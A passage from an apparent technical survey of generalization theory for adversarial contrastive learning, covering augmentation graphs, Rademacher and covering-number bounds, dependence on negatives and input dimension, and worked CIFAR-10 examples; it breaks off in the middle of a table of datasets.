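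Experiments on CIFAR-10 support the general picture. An edge joined two images if their augmented views had similar features in a pretrained network. This is an approximation, since checking every possible augmentation for an exact match is impractical. With almost no cropping, few images were joined and linear accuracy was 25%. With moderate cropping, 96.4% of the edges joined images of the same class and accuracy was 75%. With extreme cropping, 87.6% of the edges joined images of different classes and accuracy fell to 29%.

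The idea of an augmentation graph comes from HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*. In their version, the nodes are the augmented views themselves. The weight of an edge is the probability that a randomly chosen image produces both views:

w(x, x′) = E[ A(x | x̄)·A(x′ | x̄) ]

where A(x | x̄) is the chance that augmenting image x̄ gives view x. They prove that minimizing a variant of the contrastive loss is equivalent to spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing a graph into well-connected groups. If a classifier can recover the class from a view with error at most a, and splitting the graph into more pieces than it has natural clusters always cuts at least a share ρ of some piece's edge weight, then the linear classifier's error is at most about a/ρ², up to constant and logarithmic factors. The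 result also requires that the network can represent a minimizer of the loss. *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning* (2025) studies that requirement.

### Distances in place of exact overlap

Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, object that two real photographs are unlikely ever to produce exactly the same view. Their bound uses distances instead. Let d₁ be the average distance, in feature space, from a view of one image to the nearest view of another image in its class. Let d₂ be the average distance between the two most dissimilar views of one image. For positives that are two views of the same image,

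H(f) ≤ [ L(f) − τ_k·E[log(1 + N)] + d₁ + 5·d₂ ] / (1 − τ_k)

Here L and H are the ordinary losses with sums, N is the number of false negatives, and τ_k is the probability of at least one false negative. The classifier is tested on unaugmented images, as in practice. If each image's features equal the average of the features of its augmented views, the factor of 5 drops to 1.

Stronger augmentation tends to reduce d₁, because views of different images become more alike, and to increase d₂, because views of the same image become less alike. Cui and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with several crop sizes and colour-distortion probabilities. The settings with the smallest d₁ + d₂ gave the highest linear accuracy.

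However, the bound has the same problem with false negatives as Zou and Liu's when used as a numerical guarantee, and the new terms make it worse. With ten classes and a hundred negatives, 1/(1 − τ_k) is about 37,600, so a combined distance d₁ + 5·d₂ of 0.01 adds 376 to the bound. Cui and colleagues kept this factor for simplicity and point out that other treatments of the negatives could replace it.

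### What a perturbation could do to the graph

Both theories fix the assumption about positive pairs only for clean training. A literature search found no published version of the augmentation graph for adversarial contrastive learning.

Such a version could count perturbations as extra augmentations. Two views could then coincide whenever they are within 2ε of each other, since each can move by ε, and the graph would gain an edge between any two images with views that close. New edges within a class would help by shortening the chains and reducing R, but new edges between classes would let an attacked cat and an attacked dog become the same input, which no classifier can label correctly in both cases. Δ would also rise, or at best stay the same, because it would have to cover attacked views.

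A few extra links across classes could greatly loosen HaoChen and colleagues' bound. Ignoring the hidden factors, a = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1 give an error of at most 1%. If attacks raised a to 0.01 without changing ρ, the bound would rise to 100%. The edge weights also describe an attacker poorly, because a perturbation that random augmentation almost never produces has almost no weight in the graph, but an attacker can choose it every time.

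Luo and colleagues found that links across classes can occur on CIFAR-10. With the mild augmentations of supervised adversarial training, the closest training images from different classes are more than 16/255 apart, which is twice the usual attack radius. With the standard contrastive augmentations, the smallest distance is close to zero. Some photographs contain entirely black or white areas, so crops from two classes can be identical even before an attack. These distances describe only the closest pair, and a bound would depend on how many pairs are close enough to link.

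Luo and colleagues also varied the augmentation strength in ACL. The best fixed strength they report gave 41.79% robust accuracy, compared with 37.62% at the default. The latent-class bounds can't account for this difference, because augmentations don't appear in them. Luo and colleagues offer a partial theory in an appendix, which bounds the loss on test images by a worst-case loss on augmented training images plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the two distributions. But the same loss appears on both sides, so their result doesn't connect contrastive training to classification.

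The nearest existing analysis of an attacked graph is older and doesn't involve contrastive learning. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, join two data points if their distance is at most T. They take each point's feature from the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a vector that tends to separate the two most weakly connected parts of the graph. Moving every point by up to ε changes any distance by up to 2ε, so the attacked graph lies between the graphs with thresholds T − 2ε and T + 2ε. Writing λ⁻ and λ⁺ for the eigenvalues of these two Laplacians in increasing order, the features change, apart from a possible reversal of all signs, by at most

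2√2 · √( (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻) )

Suppose the data form two clusters, with points at most 4ε apart within a cluster and at least 10ε apart across clusters, and T = 6ε. Both graphs then consist of these two clusters with no edges between them, so λ₂⁺ and λ₂⁻ are zero and the attack has no effect. If the clusters were only 7ε apart, the graph with threshold 8ε could join them, and this guarantee would weaken. A theory of adversarial contrastive learning would need a similar margin between classes, but it would have to hold for all augmented views and for features that a network computes one image at a time.

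*Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness Against Label Noise* (2022) offers another technique that might help. Its proof starts from a graph with no links between subclasses, then treats added links as a perturbation of the graph's eigenvalues and eigenvectors. However, it studies errors in the labels rather than the inputs.

### Which view the attacker changes

Theories and training methods also differ in where they put the perturbation. In the risk C(f), which both Zou and Liu and Wen and colleagues analyse, it falls on the anchor alone. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, define a "hybrid" pair in which the anchor is clean and the positive is an attacked image from the same class. If a is the rule that perturbs each image, the corresponding loss with one negative is

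E[ ℓ( f(x)·f(a(x⁺)) − f(x)·f(x⁻) ) ]

The general loss in Luo and colleagues' paper lets the attacker perturb the anchor, the positive and the negatives together.

For a numerical comparison, suppose the features are unit vectors in a plane. The positive is 40° from the anchor on one side and the negative is 70° away on the other. An attack can rotate any vector it targets by up to 20°. Under the base-2 logistic loss, the strongest attacks give:

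| Attacked views | Similarity with positive | Similarity with negative | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Anchor | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| Positive | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| All three | 0.17 | 0.87 | 1.58 |

Attacking the anchor isn't always worse than attacking the positive. If the negative is instead 50° from the anchor on the same side as the positive, the smallest margin is 0.07 when the anchor is attacked and −0.14 when the positive is attacked. So neither loss bounds the other. The loss with all views attacked is at least as large as either, since the attacker can leave some views unchanged. Zou and Liu's inequality still holds with this larger loss in place of C(f), but it is weaker.

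When the attack is on the positive, the loss averaged over anchors in the latent-class model measures how far an attacked image's features have moved from the average of their own class. It doesn't measure how close those features have come to another class, which also matters for classification, because the similarity with the negative involves only clean images. Tran and colleagues therefore have to derive a robustness guarantee another way, based partly on the distance between the distributions of clean and attacked features.

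RoCL adds the attacked view as an extra positive. As *Hyperbolic Contrastive Learning* (2023) sets out, its loss has two contrastive terms:

L( x ; {x⁺, x + δ}, x⁻ ) + L( x + δ ; x⁺, x⁻ )

The first term has a clean anchor and two positives. Kim and colleagues add the exponentials of both positives inside the logarithm, so the extra positive can only lower the loss. In the example above, with the anchor rotated by 20° as the extra positive, the first term is 0.38, compared with 0.73 for ordinary clean training. This term still trains the encoder to keep clean and attacked views together, but by itself it doesn't measure a worst case.

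The second term is the anchor-attacked loss, 1.11 in the example. Since neither term can be negative, RoCL's total loss, 1.48 in the example, is at least as large as the anchor-attacked loss. Zou and Liu's inequality therefore also covers RoCL, provided that the positives are independent and the attack finds the true maximum. It wouldn't cover a method that used only the first term. The asymmetric InfoNCE of Yu and colleagues also starts from an attacked view added to the positives, so what the inequality implies for it depends on whether the full loss includes an attacked anchor.

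### Frozen encoders and fine-tuned networks

Tran and colleagues' bounds, like Zou and Liu's, concern a fixed encoder, so they guarantee nothing about a network after full adversarial fine-tuning. To see how much the protocol matters, compare the results of Luo and colleagues, who evaluated several encoders on CIFAR-10 in three ways, always with AutoAttack at radius 8/255. Their figures for robust accuracy were:

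| Pretraining | Frozen encoder, classifier trained on clean images | Frozen encoder, classifier trained on attacked images | Whole network fine-tuned on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 26.12% | 29.69% | 45.02% |
| ACL | 37.62% | 40.91% | 49.46% |
| Luo and colleagues, gradually weaker augmentation | 45.04% | 45.72% | 50.54% |
| The same, plus pseudo-label stage | 46.46% | 47.95% | 50.31% |
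| Adversarial training with labels | 46.23% | 47.00% | 48.96% |

The gap between RoCL and the first method from Luo and colleagues shrinks from almost 19 points in the first column to less than 6 in the last, so fine-tuning with labels largely makes up for a weaker encoder. Fine-tuning can also change the ranking, since the pseudo-label stage helps both frozen encoders but slightly lowers the fine-tuned result.

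The fine-tuning recipe can have a large effect. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares ordinary full fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds, with a version that first trains a robust linear classifier and starts from it. The change raised average robust accuracy by 23.64 points at the smaller of two attack radii and by 11.70 points at the larger. A fine-tuned score is therefore weak evidence about the pretrained encoder.

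Frozen encoders preserve more of that information. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, the contrastive network MoCo v3 lost 54% of its accuracy under one type of attack on ImageNet and 56% under the same type of attack after linear probing.

Zou and Liu's experiments come closest to the theory because they test the mean classifier, which the proof bounds directly. Linear classifiers trained on attacked images (the middle column) are the next closest, since they approximate the classifier in D(f). A classifier trained on clean images (the first column) may do worse than the best one, so a low score there wouldn't contradict a bound on D(f).

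The fourth row of the table is a poor test even with a frozen encoder. The pseudo-label stage trains the whole network to classify attacked images into clusters, so the encoder is no longer the product of contrastive training alone. The other contrastive methods also differ from the theory, which uses the same features for the contrastive loss and the linear classifier. Luo and colleagues, for example, apply the loss after a projection head and then replace that head with the classifier.

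These accuracies can test only the qualitative prediction that encoders trained to resist instance-wise attacks also support robust linear classifiers. Testing the inequality would also require measuring the encoder's contrastive loss under attack, with positives drawn independently from the anchor's class. On CIFAR-10, an experimenter could use the labels to choose the positives and keep the number of negatives small enough for the bound to be informative.

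## How much training data the bounds require

The sampling term G in Zou and Liu's Theorem 8 depends on how flexible the network is, because a flexible enough network could memorize the n training tuples and still do badly on new images.

### Random signs and covers

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class H of functions can match random signs. Toss a fair coin for each data point z₁, …, zₙ to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function whose values agree best with the signs, and average over all possible tosses:

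R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n)·Σᵢ σᵢ·h(zᵢ) ]

Suppose there are two data points and H contains only the constant functions +1 and −1. Half the time the two random signs agree, so one of the functions matches both and the maximum is 1. Otherwise both functions score 0, so the complexity is 0.5. The complexity would be 1 for a class with all four patterns of ±1 and 0 for a class with a single function. On 100 data points, the two constant functions have a complexity of only about 0.08, because 100 random signs usually split almost evenly between +1 and −1.

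A class that matches random signs poorly can't memorize a random sample either. Write Ĉ(f) for the average attacked loss on the training tuples, B for the largest value the loss can take, and 𝒢 for the class of attacked losses, with one function for each encoder. With at least 95% probability over the draw of the sample, every encoder f satisfies

C(f) ≤ Ĉ(f) + 2·R(𝒢) + 4.1·B/√n

G is the sum of the last two terms, up to constants.

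The usual way to bound R(𝒢) is through a covering number, N(u), the smallest number of functions needed for every function in the class to lie within a distance u of one of them. For example, with u = 0.1, the five points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover all the numbers between 0 and 1. If distance means the largest difference between corresponding entries, pairs of such numbers need 25 points, and lists of P numbers need 5^P. The logarithm of the covering number therefore grows in proportion to the number of free parameters.

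### The inner maximum

Under attack, each function in 𝒢 is a maximum over all allowed perturbations, which is hard to compute exactly even for a network with one hidden layer. A small change in the weights can also produce a very different worst perturbation, so it isn't obvious that encoders with similar weights have similar attacked losses. Both facts make it harder to bound the Rademacher complexity or build a cover.

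Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) addressed the same difficulty in supervised learning in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They wanted to explain why adversarial training on CIFAR-10 could reach about 96% robust accuracy on training images but only 47% on test images, a much larger gap than in ordinary training.

For a linear classifier with weight vector w and labels y = ±1, the maximum has a simple solution. An ℓ∞ attacker does the most damage by moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, so the worst score is

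y·(w·x) − ε·‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length at most W, then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as √d·W. Yin and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that

max( R_clean, c·ε·W·√(d/n) ) ≤ R_attacked ≤ R_clean + ε·W·√(d/n)

for some constant c between 0 and 1. The lower bound shows that attacks never reduce the complexity and that the extra term isn't just an artefact of the proof. The factor √d disappears if training limits ‖w‖₁ instead of the length of w.

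No such formula exists for networks, but Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound for them that also contains ε·√(d/n). For their upper bound, they considered networks with one hidden layer and replaced the attacked loss with a larger quantity that can be computed efficiently.

### Zou and Liu's route

Zou and Liu analyze the adversarial loss directly and allow networks with any number of layers. Their complexity bounds assume one negative sample per anchor.

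1. The hinge and logistic losses never increase as the margin grows. The largest loss an attacker can cause is therefore the loss at the smallest margin, and the maximum moves inside the loss as a minimum. Let 𝓗 be the class of these smallest margins, h(x, x⁺, x⁻) = min over x′ of f(x′)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)).
2. The contraction inequality removes the loss. If the loss changes at most η times as fast as the margin, then R(𝒢) ≤ η·R(𝓗). For the hinge loss, η = 1.
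3. A cover of the weights gives a cover of 𝓗. Each layer's weight matrix has a limited norm, so finitely many matrices come close to all the allowed ones. Combining one such matrix per layer gives a finite set of encoders.
4. Dudley's integral turns the size of the cover into a bound on R(𝓗), by adding up √(log N(u)) over all distances u.

The third step is to show that encoders with similar weights have similar smallest margins, even if their worst perturbations differ. Suppose encoder f has a higher smallest margin than encoder g. At the perturbation that is worst for g, the margin of f is at least as high as its own minimum, so the two minima differ by no more than the encoders' margins do at that perturbed image. Zou and Liu can then compare the encoders at that image alone, replacing the layers of f with those of g one at a time and adding up the changes in the output.

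For a network with J layers and P weights, this gives

N(u) ≤ (1 + 2·J·K/u)^P

where K is twice an upper limit on the size of the margin. Dudley's integral then gives

R(𝓗) ≤ (32/√n) · ∫ from 0 to K of √( P·log(1 + 2JK/u) ) du ≤ 64·√2 · K·√(J·P/n)

The last inequality uses log(1 + a) ≤ a, which is loose. With three layers, it makes the bound about three times larger than the integral.

### The bounds for linear encoders and networks

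Theorem 22 covers linear encoders, f(x) = Wx. Here the smallest margin has a formula like the one for Yin and colleagues' linear classifier, with WᵀW(x⁺ − x⁻) in place of the weight vector. The theorem allows many combinations of norms. For ℓ∞ attacks and a matrix W that stretches no vector by more than a factor w, the main part of G is, up to a constant,

η · d · w² · ( r₂² + ε·√d·r₁ ) / √n

where r₂ is the length of the longest training image, treated as a vector, and r₁ is the largest sum of an image's pixel values. The factor d comes from covering all d × d matrices in place of WᵀW. The first term in the brackets would be there without an attack, and the second is the cost of the attack. For an entirely white CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and pixel values of 1, the two terms are 3,072 and about 5,340 at the usual radius of 8/255. The attack therefore makes the bound about 2.7 times larger.

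Theorem 24 covers fully connected networks. It limits each layer's Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Let w₁, …, w_J be these limits and x_max the largest pixel value. With ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, and ℓ∞ attacks, the main part of G is, up to a constant,

η · K · √( J·P/n ), with K = 4 · d · (w₁·w₂⋯w_J)² · x_max · (x_max + ε)

An image's length is at most √d·x_max, and a layer can stretch a vector by at most the layer's norm. A clean image's feature vector therefore has length at most √d·x_max·w₁⋯w_J. This product appears twice in K because the margin multiplies two feature vectors. *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning*, which studies clean training, notes that bounds for ordinary classifiers typically contain the product of norms only once. The attack affects K only through the term x_max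 + ε, because the attacker changes only the anchor.

A linear encoder is a one-layer network, so Theorem 24 also applies to it. In that theorem, the attack adds only about 3%, compared with a factor of 2.7 in Theorem 22. The apparent effect of an attack therefore depends heavily on the proof.

Theorem 26 limits the ℓ1,∞ norm of each layer, which is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The bound has the same form, but K also contains the product of all the layer widths. For ℓ∞ attacks, Theorem 24 already implies exactly this bound, because a layer with h rows and absolute row sums of at most w has a Frobenius norm of at most √h·w.

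All three theorems need limits on the weights. Zou and Liu point out that without these limits, a network could fit almost any pattern of random signs, and no finite set of encoders would cover the class.

### A worked example for CIFAR-10

This example, which is not from Zou and Liu's paper, illustrates the size of Theorem 24's bound. The encoder is fully connected, with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 128 outputs. Each layer has a Frobenius norm of at most 2, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the radius is 8/255. There are 50,000 independent tuples with one negative each, and the loss is the hinge loss.

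- The network has P = 3,072·256 + 256·256 + 256·128 = 884,736 weights.
- The product of the three norm limits is 8, so K = 4 · 3,072 · 64 · 1.031 ≈ 811,000.
- The remaining factor is √(3 · 884,736/50,000) ≈ 7.29.

The main term is therefore about 5.9 million before the constants in the proof, which would multiply it by 181. The margin can't exceed K/2 in size, so the hinge loss can't exceed about 406,000. The bound is vacuous because, even without those constants, it allows a gap about 15 times larger than any possible loss. The smaller term, 4.1·B/√n, is about 7,400.

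The all-zero encoder has a contrastive risk of 1, so a useful guarantee needs a gap G well below 1. The main term falls to 1 only at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ tuples, before constants are included.

Counting parameters in a different way doesn't solve the problem. *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* gives a bound for clean training in which the weight norms appear only inside a logarithm. With the numbers above, the bound is about 21 times the largest possible loss, before constants, which is no improvement if the loss can reach 406,000. The bound would help more with cosine similarities, which keep the loss small, but it would still be vacuous because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

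A vacuous bound can still show which quantities the argument depends on. For example, using four times as many tuples halves the bound, and doubling the norm limit of one layer quadruples it. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual gap may behave differently. Zou and Liu also recommend keeping the inputs small. Rescaling pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 makes K about 65,000 times smaller if the weight limits stay the same. But the network would need first-layer weights 255 times larger to compute the same features, which cancels the gain.

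The bound also does little to explain why attacks make generalization harder. Setting ε to zero lowers the main term only from 5.9 to 5.7 million, and this 3% difference doesn't account for the large extra gap that Yin and colleagues described in supervised training. Wen and colleagues improve the rate at which the gap shrinks with n, while Tran and colleagues' bounds use the sharpness of the loss around the trained weights.

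### Penalizing the weights

Since K contains the layer norms, Zou and Liu tested whether penalizing them improves robustness. They trained encoders to minimize

Ĉ(f) + λ · Σ_l ‖W_l‖_F

where ‖W_l‖_F is the Frobenius norm of layer l and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network, the mean classifier and the two attacks, PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), were the same as in their experiments with blocks. The robust accuracies for CIFAR-10 were:

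| Attack and radius | λ = 0 | λ = 0.002 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.01 | 67.67% | 69.25% | 68.59% | 67.65% |
| PGD, 0.02 | 46.71% | 48.17% | 48.17% | 48.16% |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 67.28% | 68.79% | 68.80% | 68.80% |
| FGSM, 0.02 | 45.93% | 45.94% | 45.92% | 55.64% |

In the first three rows, the best penalty adds about 1.5 points. In the second and third rows, all three penalties give nearly the same gain, even though the strongest is 100 times the weakest. If smaller norms were improving generalization, a strong penalty should usually have a different effect from a weak one.

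The last row has no gain until λ = 0.2, where robust accuracy rises by almost 10 points. Clean accuracy rises more, from 54.28% to 66.68%, so this encoder is better overall than the one without a penalty but loses slightly more accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-100, the best penalty in each row added between 0.15 and 1.42 points.

These results only weakly support Theorem 24, though Zou and Liu consider them consistent with it. The tables give one figure per setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so gains of about a point could be chance. The theorem concerns the gap between training and expected loss, which the tables don't report. The runs with λ = 0 already used weight decay, a standard technique that also shrinks the weights, so the experiment compares two amounts of regularization.

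### Reusing images across tuples

The bounds also require the n tuples to be independent. A tuple with one negative contains three images, so the 50,000 tuples in the worked example would need 150,000 different images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, enough for 16,666 tuples that share no images. With that many tuples, the main term rises to about 10 million. With 1,022 negatives per anchor, the number in Jiang and colleagues' batches, the images would be enough for only 48 tuples. In practice, training reuses each image in many tuples, so the tuples are not independent.

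Nong and Ledent (2025) analyse this reuse for clean training with labels in *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings*. They start from a fixed pool of m independently drawn, labelled images. Each tuple takes its anchor and positive from one class and its negatives from the other classes, so there are no false negatives.

Nong and Ledent's proof uses the theory of U-statistics, which are averages of a function over all the tuples that a sample can form. Shuffling the images and cutting the list into separate tuples produces tuples that share no images. These tuples are independent, so the usual tools apply to their average loss. Averaging this loss over all possible shuffles gives the average loss over all tuples. Nong and Ledent apply a version of this argument separately to each class, because randomly chosen images usually don't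 form a valid tuple.

For an encoder trained on all valid tuples, the gap to the best possible encoder shrinks as 1/√m̃, where

m̃ = m · min( ρ_min/2, (1 − ρ_max)/k )

and ρ_min and ρ_max are the frequencies of the rarest and most common classes. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, m̃ is 2,500 with up to 18 negatives, but only 44 with 1,022. The second figure is close to the 48 separate tuples that the images could form. Bounds that count tuples hide this cost, since each tuple uses up k + 2 images.

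Training on all valid tuples usually takes too much computation. If training uses n tuples drawn at random from the pool, the bound gains a term of order 1/√n. Drawing more tuples reduces this term but not the one that depends on m̃, so making the whole bound arbitrarily small requires new images.

Nong and Ledent also tested reuse on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained small networks either on 100 separate tuples or on a varying number of tuples recombined from the same images. Recombined tuples soon gave better results, both on the contrastive loss and for a linear classifier, and with enough of them the results came close to training on every valid tuple. Reuse also did better in the test with 10,000 separate tuples. The bounds show only that reuse does no serious harm, not that it helps, because they shrink at a similar rate in the number of images with or without it.

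The dependence on ρ_min is a weakness when some classes are very rare. If one of a hundred classes supplies only one image in 10,000, m̃ is at most m/20,000, even though that class hardly affects the overall loss. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) removed this dependence by letting the estimates for rare classes be less accurate. If no class makes up more than half the data and the pool is large compared with k², the number of images required grows with the larger of the number of classes and the number of negatives, however unequal the class sizes are.

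They also proposed a different estimator for problems with many classes. It averages the loss over tuples that may contain false negatives, then subtracts an estimate of their contribution. The leading term in the number of images it requires grows as k/(1 − τ_k)², where τ_k is again the chance of at least one false negative. With 100 negatives and 1,000 equally common classes, this factor is about 122. With 100 classes it is about 750, because most tuples then contain a false negative.

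Neither paper considers attacks. The shuffling argument should still work for the attacked loss, since it applies to any bounded function of a tuple. Zou and Liu's bounds could supply the complexity term. As an intermediate step, the 2026 paper also bounds the risk with false negatives left in, which is the unattacked version of the risk that Zou and Liu study. But the resulting bound would still contain the factor K, with m̃ in place of n. For the worked example, the main term would rise from 5.9 million to about 26 million.

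## How the bounds depend on negatives and input dimension

Early bounds on the generalization gap grow linearly with k, the number of negatives per anchor. For an encoder with h output features and n training tuples, Arora and colleagues' bound for clean training is of order k·√(h/n), and Wen and colleagues describe Zou and Liu's bounds for attacked training as linear in k too. In practice, more negatives tend to help, and MoCo, a contrastive method from He and colleagues, used 65,536. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning*, pointed out that with this many negatives, Arora and colleagues' bound is vacuous unless n is at least 65,536²·h, or about 550 billion tuples for 128 features.

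### Removing the factor k from clean training

Lei and colleagues removed the factor by measuring the largest change in any single margin instead of the Euclidean distance between the margin vectors. The hinge and logistic losses never change by more than this largest change. Suppose that replacing one encoder with another changes each of 10,000 margins by 0.01. The Euclidean distance is √10,000 · 0.01 = 1, so a proof that uses it has to allow the loss to change by 1, whereas a proof that uses the largest change has to allow only 0.01.

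The proof splits each tuple into k triples, each made up of the anchor, the positive and one negative. If two encoders' margins agree to within u on all n·k triples, their losses agree to within u on all n tuples. A cover for the margins on the triples is therefore also a cover for the losses on the tuples. With m = n·k, its size N(u) satisfies

log N(u) ≤ 1 + c · (m·R_m²/u²) · log²(c′·m/u²)

where R_m is the Rademacher complexity of the margins on the worst choice of m triples, and c and c′ don't depend on k. R_m usually shrinks as 1/√m, so m·R_m² stays roughly constant and k survives only inside the logarithm. The gap is then of order √(h/n), apart from logarithmic factors.

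*Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* also gives bounds that grow at most logarithmically with k, the number of negatives, using a simpler covering argument. Its parameter-counting bound doesn't depend on k.

### Covering the attacker's choices

Under attack, the loss on a tuple is a maximum over infinitely many perturbations, so a finite set of triples no longer determines it. Wen and colleagues address this by adapting a technique that Mustafa, Lei and Kloft used for supervised learning in 2022. They choose M perturbations so that every allowed perturbation is close to one of them, and treat each anchor with each chosen perturbation as a separate sample, which gives n·k·M triples.

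Suppose the margin changes at most s times as fast as the perturbation, and every allowed perturbation is within u/(2s) of one of the chosen perturbations. Then Lemma 1 implies that if two encoders' margins agree to within u/2 on all n·k·M triples, their attacked losses agree to within u on every tuple. Like Zou and Liu's proof, the argument compares the two encoders at a single perturbation. Here it is the chosen perturbation nearest to the worst one for the encoder with the larger attacked loss. With the hinge or logistic loss, moving from the worst perturbation to the chosen one lowers that encoder's loss by at most u/2, and switching to the other encoder lowers the loss by at most another u/2.

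Theorem 1 then bounds the size of the cover as in clean training, but with m = n·k·M. By Theorem 2, the gap is of order

log(n·k·M) / √n

apart from a further factor of about log n and quantities such as the length of the features. Raising k from 256 to 4,096 multiplies a linear bound by 16 but adds only log 16 ≈ 2.8 to this logarithm.

In *Generalization Bounds with Logarithmic Negative-Sample Dependence for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) also obtain a bound that is logarithmic in the number of negatives. Like Wen and colleagues, they rely on the Lipschitz continuity of the loss, which limits how fast it can change, and they cover both linear encoders and deep networks. Wen and colleagues add a faster rate when the training loss is small.

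### The dimension inside the logarithm

The logarithm also contains M, which is enormous for images. Just as a cover of the weights grows exponentially with the number of weights, a cover of the perturbations grows exponentially with the input dimension d. For a linear encoder x ↦ Wx under ℓ∞ attacks, Theorem 5 of Wen and colleagues has

M = (12 · n · w² · r₂ · √d · ε)^d

where w limits the Frobenius norm of W, r₂ is the length of the longest image, and the loss has slope at most 1. Taking the logarithm brings the exponent d down as a factor.

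For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072. With n = 50,000, w = 1, pixel values from 0 to 1 and a radius of 8/255, the expression in brackets is about 58 million. Its logarithm is 17.9, so log M is about 54,900, and M itself has about 23,800 digits. Setting w, r₂ and √d·ε all to 1 still leaves log M at about 40,900. With the realistic values, the full logarithm changes as follows:

| Images | Negatives k | log(n·k·M) |
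|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, colour | 256 | 54,922 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 4,096 | 54,925 |
| 16 × 16, colour | 256 | 12,678 |

Using sixteen times as many negatives raises the logarithm by 0.005%, while halving the width and height of the images lowers it by 77%. The bound is therefore practically independent of the number of negatives k but roughly proportional to the input dimension d. Dividing the logarithm by √n gives about 246. Even with every other factor set to 1, reducing this ratio to 1 would take about 8.4 billion tuples.

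Wen and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on dimension and suggest two ways to reduce it. One is to constrain the first layer with a different norm, the p-norm of the column lengths of W, where each column multiplies one pixel value. Setting p = 2 gives the Frobenius norm, and p = 1 gives the sum of the lengths. For ℓ∞ attacks, p = 1 removes the factor √d from the brackets. With the other numbers unchanged, log M falls only to about 42,600, because the exponent is still d.

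The theorem also contains a factor √(p* − 1), where p* = p/(p − 1), which is infinite when p is exactly 1. A value of p slightly above 1 keeps this factor finite. With p = 16/15, for example, the factor is about 3.9, and √d ≈ 55 becomes d^(1/16) ≈ 1.7.

The other suggestion is to project the inputs to a lower dimension, which reduces the exponent. With 128 dimensions, log M would be around 2,300 if the expression in brackets stayed about the same. This works if the projection is fixed before training and comes before the encoder, because perturbations that produce the same projected image are then equivalent. However, the projection discards information the classifier may need.

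Theorem 6 extends the bound to networks. For the three-layer encoder in the worked example for CIFAR-10, with one negative per anchor, its main term is about 106 million before constants, compared with 5.9 million for Zou and Liu's Theorem 24. If Zou and Liu's bound grows in proportion to k, the number of negatives, Theorem 6's bound becomes smaller at about 18 negatives and is about 14 times smaller at 256. The hidden constants make this comparison rough, and both bounds are far above the largest possible hinge loss of about 406,000.

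The bounds may not need to depend on k or M. For every encoder, Zou and Liu's cover contains one whose features are close to that encoder's at every allowed image, attacked or not. If two encoders are this close, all k of their margins are close at every perturbation, and so are their hinge or logistic losses under attack. The size of the cover depends on the number of weights, but not on k or the number of perturbations. This suggests that the linear growth in k comes from the method of proof, not from adversarial contrastive learning itself.

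### A faster rate when the training loss is small

Theorem 4 of Wen and colleagues improves the dependence on n when the encoder fits the attacked training data well. Apart from constants, it bounds the gap by

a²/n + a·√(Ĉ(f)/n)

where Ĉ(f) is the attacked training loss and a collects the limits on the loss and the features, together with the logarithmic factors. If Ĉ(f) is zero, only the first term remains, and the gap shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Wen and colleagues describe this as the first such bound for adversarial contrastive learning. Lei and colleagues had already proved a similar result for clean training.

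The theorem requires the loss to flatten out as it approaches zero. Let A and B be the attacked losses of two encoders on the same tuple, and let v be the largest difference between their margins over all perturbations and negatives. The condition is

|A − B| ≤ λ · √(max(A, B)) · v

for some constant λ. The logistic loss satisfies the clean version with λ = 2, as Lei and colleagues note. The attacked version then follows by comparing the two encoders at the perturbation that is worst for the one with the larger loss. Dividing the similarities by a temperature t raises λ to 2/t. The hinge loss fails the condition because its slope stays at 1 until the loss reaches zero.

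InfoNCE therefore meets the smoothness condition, but its training loss is often far from zero. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the loss is at least log(1 + k·e^(−2/t)), which is about 2.98 with t = 0.5 and the 1,022 negatives in Jiang and colleagues' batches. A lower temperature brings this minimum close to zero, but in the latent-class model with ten equally common classes, negatives from the anchor's own class keep the expected loss above about 4.6 at any temperature. An encoder with almost no training loss would then have a gap of at least 4.6 between expected and training loss, so the fast rate can't apply once n is large enough to make the bound small.

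The fast rate also doesn't help with the dimension. The term a²/n is the square of a/√n, so it is smaller only if a/√n is below 1. For CIFAR-10, the logarithm alone makes a/√n about 246 and a²/n about 60,000.

### Experiments on dimension and regularization

Wen and colleagues tested two qualitative predictions, that the gap should shrink with lower input dimension and with a penalty on the first layer. They used six datasets:

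| Dataset | Examples | Dimensions compared | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 178 | 13, 7, 3 | One layer |
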